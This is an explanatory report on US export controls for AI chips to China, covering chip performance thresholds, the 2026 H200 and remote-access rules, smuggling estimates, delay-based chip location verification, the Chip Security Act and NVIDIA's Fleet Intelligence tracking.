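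A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. Dividing memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives the ceiling on decode speed for one user:

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second.

So the H20 can generate text about 19 percent faster than the H100 with 15 percent of its TPP. It also has 26 gigabytes left for the KV cache, compared with 10 on the H100. For a model with the layout of Llama 3 70B and a 16-bit cache, the H20 has room for about 79,000 tokens and the H100 for about 30,000.

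The H20 loses this lead when many people share it, because it reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users. The H100 is faster from about 44 users on, though that number is higher for long texts. The H20 is also much slower at prefill. Reading a 100,000-token prompt into the same model takes at least 47 seconds on an H20 and 7 on an H100, not counting the attention step. The gap is similar in training, where matching the arithmetic of one H100 would take almost seven H20s.

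An operator can avoid part of this weakness by using H20s only for decode and running prefill on other chips. TPP reasonably indicates a chip's usefulness for training and prefill. But the H20's TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, even though the H20 can perform decode slightly better, so a rule based only on arithmetic fails to restrict much of the capacity to run models.

### The case for limiting bandwidth

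The US government seems to have reached the same conclusion. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that the H20, and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, would need a licence for export to China. NVIDIA put the resulting charge at $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reports that the Commerce Department reversed the halt in August, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and production stopped later that month.

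Reasoning models have made a bandwidth limit more attractive because they write so much. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of decode, because the model writes out many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Companies doing this kind of work would find a large stock of H20s more valuable than you would expect from its TPP.

Chinese companies could also get scarce memory by buying finished chips. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of certain high-bandwidth memory sold as separate stacks, but a chip such as the H20 came with 96 gigabytes of it attached.

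One objection to limiting bandwidth is that it is easier to make up for than arithmetic. Buyers can combine the memory of several slower chips, and developers can use mixture-of-experts models or fewer bits per weight. Going from 16 to 4 bits more than makes up for the difference in bandwidth between an A800 and an H200. This is a good reason not to expect too much of a bandwidth limit, but the limit still has some effect, because better software speeds up a fast chip as much as a slow one, and using more chips takes more power and more communication between them.

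A more basic objection is that the right limit depends on the government's aim. If it only wants to slow the training of new models, it should mostly limit arithmetic speed, and a bandwidth limit will block sales of chips that are poor at training anyway. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argues that such lost sales help Chinese rivals. If the government also wants to limit how many copies of a model a country can run, or how many tokens it can generate, limiting arithmetic speed alone isn't enough.

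### The 2026 terms for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The formal terms followed on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously refused nearly all such applications. Under the new policy, it considers each one on its merits if the chip has

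- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

BIS appears to have set these ceilings to fit two existing products. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a percent under the ceiling, and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The B200 exceeds both ceilings. Although the policy limits bandwidth, it is much looser than the 2025 licence requirement, since the H200 has 20 percent more bandwidth than the H20 and almost seven times the arithmetic throughput.

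The policy makes it hard to release another chip like the H20. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, and its total shipments to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

Before export, a US-based laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment in the United States. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed, although only the first two have ceilings. The exporter also has to show that the sale won't delay American orders, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users from China or seven other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't name.

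BIS's definition of memory bandwidth counts DRAM both in the chip's package and on the circuit board, so a designer could not get under the limit by moving memory from one to the other. But the definition covers only DRAM, so it leaves out the on-chip memory that Groq's chips rely on. It also leaves out memory that a chip reaches through its links to other devices, as in Microsoft's proposed FengHuang design. These gaps matter little while only products from before January 2026 qualify, but they would matter if BIS used the same measure to decide which new chips need a licence.

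### How many H200s reached China

Chinese buyers needed more than American approval. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, they could buy up to 75,000 chips but had received none. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 for each company. If both figures are per company, the United States had approved between 750,000 and a million chips in total.

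The Chinese government held back most of the H200s. It wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and Engadget reports that it also worries about hidden vulnerabilities because the H200s pass through American territory on the way. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026: *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. James adds that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland.

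On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre chips, including the H200, to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has given no reason and has not said whether the halt is permanent. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, published in early December, reports that Huang has since returned as chief executive and defended sales to China before Congress, but it mentions no new shipments.

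Deliveries to the mainland therefore probably amount to tens of thousands of chips. Financial Express, again citing Reuters, says that several large internet companies have about 10,000 each and that around 600,000 more are waiting in Hong Kong. The larger number is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter ended 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Intermediaries may own some of the chips, NVIDIA may have booked some sales in other quarters, or the estimate may be too high.

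### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies also used American chips without importing them, by renting time on GPUs in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Their foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy the chips, because the 2023 licence requirement covers companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But BIS had long advised that providing computing power as a service did not count as an export.

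The Biden administration had tried a broader approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

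The Diffusion Rule's replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally abolishes the earlier rule, including the control on weights, and adds limits on renting, on sales to five countries and on chip designers. The rule covers the same kinds of chips as before, but it refers to chips and models as "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The bureau published it as an interim final rule, so it already applies while the agency collects comments until 19 January 2027.

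### The 12 million limit

The central provision concerns data centres outside the United States. Anyone who supplies one with controlled chips needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, the limit is

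12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the TPP of 757 H100s.

BIS again counts only arithmetic, which makes some chips a better choice than others for an operator close to the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
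|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2,536 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3,634 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2,664 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1,776 |

The TPP figures come from National Law Review and the bandwidths from data sheets. Based on the bandwidths, an operator who mainly wants to generate text for Chinese customers could offer about twice as much with H200s as with the newer B300s. The H200s would need more space and electricity, but the rule treats the two sets of chips as nearly equal.

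The limit is low for a large AI company. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to 32 million TPP, so renting them abroad would now require a licence. A company could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 within the limit, since the 2.8 million GPU-hours would take about five months on 757 H100s. But it could not keep up with developers who use many times as much computing.

Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS combines the totals for "linked data centers" that share work over a network. The wording seems to let a Chinese company rent from several unrelated operators who each stay under the limit. But BIS might treat the operators' sites as linked if the company trained a single model across them.

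### What sellers and data centres have to know

A chip seller must now obtain a data centre's checks on the customers who will rent the chips, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Obligations continue after the sale. An operator who bought chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to Chinese customers needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

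Chips used only to rank or suggest products and content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption covers an online shop's recommendations but not a system that generates new content. National Law Review also notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there.

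BIS added a second test by reinterpreting its 2023 rule. It now says that exporting chips "for" a Chinese company includes sending them to a data centre where that company uses more than half the computing power. A site with 400 H100s, far below 12 million TPP, would fail this test if it rented 250 of them to one Chinese firm. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that the 2023 rule has always meant this and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Many operators had relied on the earlier advice about computing services, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable.

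BIS's authority to regulate renting at all is also open to dispute. Export law gives it power over goods, software and technology that cross a border, and a customer who rents a GPU receives none of these. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power explicitly, but Congress has not passed the bill. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale therefore doubts that the agency has authority for every part of the rule. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the text, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The parts on renting have a stronger legal basis where they restrict new shipments of chips than where they restrict what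 a foreign owner does with chips it already has.

### Approving the designer

A company that can neither buy nor rent an American chip might design its own and have a foreign foundry make it. The foundry has trouble judging such an order because it may not know what the finished product will do. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this by presuming that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips until someone shows otherwise. A foundry could overcome the presumption by, among other things, working for a designer that BIS had "approved" or that met the conditions to count as "authorized". Companies have to apply before BIS will list them as approved, according to an April notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

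The November rule makes this much stricter. It removes two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers from China, other restricted countries and the five countries that now need licences. Foundries and packaging companies also need a licence to ship such chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Only designers from Taiwan and certain countries that BIS treats as partners can count as authorized. Holland & Knight notes that Israel is not among them, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

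This differs from the limits that produced the H800 and H20, which let NVIDIA change a specification to meet a threshold and sell the chip without asking permission. An unapproved designer has no such threshold to meet, because the licence depends on who the designer is and whether BIS consents.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees an unacceptably high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China. It decides licence applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals that involve only companies with prior approval.

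Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence in the five countries, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must include the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore install B300s in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor waits for a US licensing decision. The report shows where the supplier sent the chips, but it doesn't show whether they were later moved.

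## Proving which chip is where

Many AI chips pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the company that uses them. Each sale is a chance to divert them, as Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a typical route, in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

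Nobody knows how many chips have taken such routes. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of a chip-tracking bill, gives 140,000 for 2024 alone, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered little more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to extrapolate the totals from those.

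One group of smugglers tried to move processors worth more than $160 million, according to US prosecutors cited by TRT World. At the price per chip implied by the 2024 estimate, that is 3,200 to 4,500 chips, or about 1 percent of 450,000. NVIDIA said in October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was negligible compared with China's existing computing capacity, Infobae reports. That statement doesn't cover undetected diversion, which the estimates try to include.

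### How a chip proves its identity

To verify where a chip is, an inspector first has to confirm which chip is responding. Serial numbers are easy to copy, and a chip's owner can make ordinary software report any name. Current AI chips have a better method of proving their identity, which begins when they start up.

When a chip powers on, it runs a small program that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuits. This program loads the first piece of firmware and calculates its hash, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes. It then checks the manufacturer's digital signature on that hash. The manufacturer creates signatures with a secret private key, and the chip checks them with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. If the signature is valid, the chip starts this piece of firmware, which then checks the next in the same way. This process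 is called secure boot, and Gu and colleagues traced it on the H100.

The chip can also record each hash where later software cannot rewrite it, which leaves a record of the firmware the chip started. To request an attestation, a verifier, such as a customer or a regulator, sends the chip a random number. The chip's security circuit adds the recorded hashes, signs the whole message with a second key, which comes from the chip's built-in secret, and sends it back. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to one of its chips, then compares the hashes with those of approved firmware. Because the random number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer.

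Some of the industry is moving to security circuits whose design outsiders can inspect. One example is Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that holds the secret and starts the chain of checks. PUFsecurity (2026), a supplier of such circuits, says in a press release that makers of server-management, memory and networking chips already use its components in Caliptra products.

Chip makers developed attestation for GPUs mainly to support confidential computing. The owner of a rented server can normally read whatever is in its memory. With confidential computing, the server's main processor keeps the customer's software in an encrypted area of memory that the owner's software can't read. Before sending any data, the customer asks for attestations from both the processor and the GPU, because without them the data might go to a program that imitates a GPU. The GPU and the protected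 area then agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything that passes between them. A hospital can use this to process patient records in another company's data centre, and an AI developer can run its model there without handing over a readable copy of the weights.

An attestation contains nothing about where the chip is, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

### Measuring distance by delay

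Satellite navigation is an unreliable way to prove where a chip is, because GPS signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites an experiment in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Internet addresses are also unreliable, because an owner can route traffic through another country. The report therefore recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far the chip can be from the sender.

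The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and returns it, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and the message has to travel both ways, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, then

distance ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150 × t kilometres.

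Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A server in Singapore must therefore wait at least 2 × 3,800 ÷ 300 ≈ 25 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shanghai. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shanghai.

The location check needs both the signature and the timing. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in its place. The computer receives the random number almost at once but can't sign it, because the key is inside the chip. It has to forward the number to Shanghai and wait at least 25 milliseconds for the signature. It can't collect signatures in advance either, because the numbers are unpredictable. The server measures the delay with its own clock, so the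 owner gains nothing by changing the chip's time.

How fast the reply has to be depends on the nearest place the inspector wants to rule out. The table applies the formula to several pairs of places.

| Server in | Place to rule out | Distance (km) | Reply must take less than (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shanghai | 3,800 | 25 |
| Singapore | Hainan, in southern China | 2,000 | 13 |
| Seoul | Qingdao, in eastern China | 600 | 4 |
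| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 | 0.7 |

A slow reply does not prove where a chip is, because light in a glass fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500, partly because it passed through Stockholm twice. In the ping data that IAPS examined, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond delay allows a distance of up to 53,400 kilometres, which is greater than the distance between any two points on Earth.

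The chip's processing time also adds to the delay. If the security circuit took 20 milliseconds to sign, even a server in the same building could establish only that the chip was within 3,000 kilometres. The server could subtract the normal signing time, but then an owner who sped up signing could make the chip seem closer than it is.

In trials with real ping times, IAPS found that the strict speed-of-light limit might fail to clear a chip in more than half of cases, even though the chip was fairly close to the server. Inspectors can reduce these failures by putting servers nearer to the chips. IAPS thinks several servers per region would be enough for the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from China and Russia, but East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each large city or subregion. For instance, a server in Tokyo can't clear a chip in Seoul, because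 the nearest part of north-eastern China is about as far from Tokyo as Seoul is.

Estimates of precision vary because they assume different networks of servers. CAIS Action Fund mentions about 50 miles (80 kilometres). By the formula, that requires a reply in just over half a millisecond, so the server would have to be close to the data centre. IAPS gives a range from 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Even a precision of 1,000 kilometres is enough to show that a chip in Brazil is not in China.

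### How an owner could cheat

An owner can easily make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that this only widens the area where the chip might be. A delay therefore can't help a chip in China pass as one in Singapore, but the inspector has to treat slow replies as failures and investigate them.

Delaying replies is more useful to a dishonest owner when an inspector uses several servers to pinpoint a chip. Each reply gives a circle around one server, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. The owner can move the chip's apparent position by delaying replies to some servers more than others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which such delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Someone who hacks the servers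 can also move it by falsifying their measurements. In another study, attackers who controlled a third of the servers moved the apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

Making a chip seem closer is harder, and whether an owner can do it depends on the limit the inspector chooses. Inspectors may allow for ordinary internet delays so that fewer honest owners fail the check. A smuggler could then rent a private optical fibre, which avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet, and reply faster than the inspector expects. IAPS estimates that a fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, affordable for anyone running a large cluster of smuggled chips. No fibre can beat a limit based on the speed of light, but many honest owners fail a check that strict.

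The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, and someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper by Tee and Happel presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes recognising a GPU by measurable physical traits instead, since even chips of the same model differ slightly. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

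The tests were too small to show that the method would work for a whole industry. Suppose it confused one pair of chips in 10,000. A test of 20 chips has only 190 pairs, so it would probably reveal no mistakes. In a fleet of 100,000, each chip would have about ten lookalikes, and a smuggler might find one to leave behind in Singapore. The method would also have to identify the chip during the timed exchange, because otherwise one chip could prove its identity while a different one answered quickly.

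### What has worked so far

Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security, Reuters reports, citing two people who know the company's operations. Google has no reason to fake these locations, but an export regulator has to check owners who may be smugglers.

Developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. According to Transformer, they used landmark servers rented from Google's cloud and the GPUs' existing ability to prove their identity. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. Existing chips could therefore support these checks after a software update. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts work together, but weaker evidence that they would withstand a determined smuggler or produce few false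 alarms across a million chips.

### Comparing the options

CSET published the most thorough comparison in September 2026. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assess five kinds of check:

- inspectors visit the data centre
- the owner mails chips in for inspection
- the owner shows the chips on video
- software keeps an inventory of the chips
- a geolocation system locates them by GPS, network connections or the delay of a reply.

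The four tests for a method of locating chips are whether outsiders can verify the result, whether it is accurate, whether it is secure against cheating and whether inspectors can repeat it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits and delay measurements pass all four. The other methods all fall short on security.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Delay measurements found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits did in every scenario. They also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because one server can check many chips, while an inspector has to travel to each site. The simulations are strong evidence about which method is cheaper if the researchers' range of assumptions includes the real costs. They can't show how much smuggling either method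 would prevent, and Feldgoise calls the amount of deterrence unknowable.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS has given lower figures that are hard to reconcile with each other. Its 2024 report estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, called for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would pay for only about 13 servers over three years. The earlier figure may assume a small system for a few high-risk routes. Even $12.5 million is only the price of 250 to 350 smuggled chips, but it excludes the cost of staff to follow up each failed check.

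CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that one body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. A chip maker that ran them would have a conflict of interest, since it could lose a customer if a check failed.

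A central register matters because delay measurements alone can't reveal that a chip is missing. If a smuggled chip never connects to a landmark server, there is no reply to measure, and someone can notice its absence only if they know that the chip exists and where it should be.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes and criticises the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, but acknowledges that she has no legal experience.

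The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could use hardware, firmware, software or physical measures, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Delay measurements and periodic visits to the data centre would both qualify. According to CAIS Action Fund, a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could instead certify that it keeps the chips under secure control.

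A certificate rests on the company's word. A visit is better evidence, but Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be a surprise. An owner who knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. The committee's version leaves the Commerce Department free to require random visits but doesn't oblige it to.

The deadlines have become longer since 2025, as Rehman's comparison shows.

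| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |

After the assessment, the Commerce Department would have up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would be compulsory by December 2027 and stronger ones perhaps not until December 2030. The stronger ones are also now optional, because the committee replaced "shall" with "may". The department could move faster, and it probably has the means to do so for the basic checks. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments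 could put in place within about a year, and an IAPS estimate in Transformer is that location checks could take as little as six months.

Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has stayed where it belongs after a reasonable time to repair any fault. They would also have to report signs of tampering. The Commerce Department could keep a central record of every exported chip's location and user, which would make missing chips noticeable, but the bill does not require it to.

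An older version of the bill bars anyone from reading it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund quotes this clause and maintains that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause only prevents the government from using the bill to order one. It does not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. Infobae, reporting in November 2026, describes the bill as a way to find diverted chips without disabling them, so a chip that fails its check in China would keep working.

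In early December, the Chip Security Act was still a proposal. Its best chance of becoming law soon is being included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on a common text, which Rehman expected in December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of chip bills that members of his committee want included (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

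In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gives up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass. The article also quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the proposal to the defence bill prevents proper debate about it.

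### Industry objections and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and warned of burdensome tracking requirements. Some fear that foreign customers will turn to other suppliers if American chips report their location. Chinese officials have questioned NVIDIA about possible hidden access.

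One technical objection is that some secure data centres have no connection to the internet, so their chips can't answer a landmark server. The bill deals with this by allowing visits and certificates. A stronger objection is that nobody has tested the system at full scale, and false alarms could be common even if the timing works in principle. But a company can't test a worldwide system without deploying one, so requiring a full-scale test first could delay the law indefinitely. CSET suggests a trial period with several methods, which would produce the missing evidence.

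Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said that of course they could meet the technical requirements, but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA has not confirmed his account and did not answer requests for comment, according to Infobae. Foster has an interest in passing the bill, but NVIDIA has said something similar in public. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

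NVIDIA may be able to build the software even if its trade association is right to doubt that the whole system, with its servers, resellers and reporting duties, would work. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has built much of the necessary software. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install to monitor the condition and inventory of their GPUs. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official said the software estimates where a chip is by using the chip's confidential-computing functions and the delay of messages to NVIDIA's servers. The company planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and was looking for ways to support older ones. The software was optional, so a smuggler could choose not to install it.

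On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, software that will verify which chips they have and where the chips are for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

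This is a large test, but 100,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. The requirement covers only some cloud companies. Unless NVIDIA extends it to resellers and their customers, smugglers can keep using shell companies that never run a cloud service. NVIDIA also operates the servers that measure the delay, which is the conflict of interest that CSET's researchers want to avoid. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the announcement could ease some of the concerns behind the Chip Security Act. A law would still help, because NVIDIA can change its policy at any time and the policy doesn't bind other chip makers.

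### The Megaspeed case and the December hearings

NVIDIA announced these measures the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began answering questions in Congress about smuggling. Many concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was one of NVIDIA's major customers. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. In late November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a list of companies that need a US licence to buy advanced technology. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is conducting its own investigation, as WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports.

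NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the decision after inspections of some shipments were blocked. He said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

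The blocked inspections show a practical weakness of relying on visits. A seller that can't get into a building can't tell from the visit whether the chips are there. If Megaspeed's chips had been responding to landmark servers near their declared locations, NVIDIA could have cleared many of them within minutes and concentrated on the rest. But this would have worked only if Megaspeed had connected the chips and NVIDIA had known where each one was supposed to be.

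In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At the Senate hearing he also conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He blamed a vast supply chain in which the chips leak out somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that NVIDIA had never knowingly diverted chips and had complied with export law.

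His admission weakens the case for relying on the companies' ordinary sales records to check where chips are, though it settles little about how many chips are involved. If NVIDIA can't follow its chips through several resales, a regulator working from the same records can't either. Teter had testified privately to two House committees the day before. Lawmakers said afterwards that he contradicted Huang and left them doubting how strictly NVIDIA had followed the law, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

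Even a perfect location check would miss Chinese users who use a chip remotely. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that a GPU in Singapore might be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It would respond to the landmark server equally fast in both cases. BIS's November rule on renting covers the second case, but enforcing it depends on what data centres know about their customers and are willing to report.

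## Chips and models that run only with permission

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Several designs would stop or slow a chip unless someone with a cryptographic key renews its permission. Developers can already lock a single model in much the same way.

### Weights that only approved hardware can unlock

A developer that wants customers to run its model on their own servers normally has to give them a readable copy of the weights. With confidential computing, it can send an encrypted copy and hold back the key. When a customer's server starts, the developer checks attestations from the processor and the GPU, then sends the key to a protected area of memory. Software there decrypts the weights and answers prompts, so the customer can use the model but can't read its weights.

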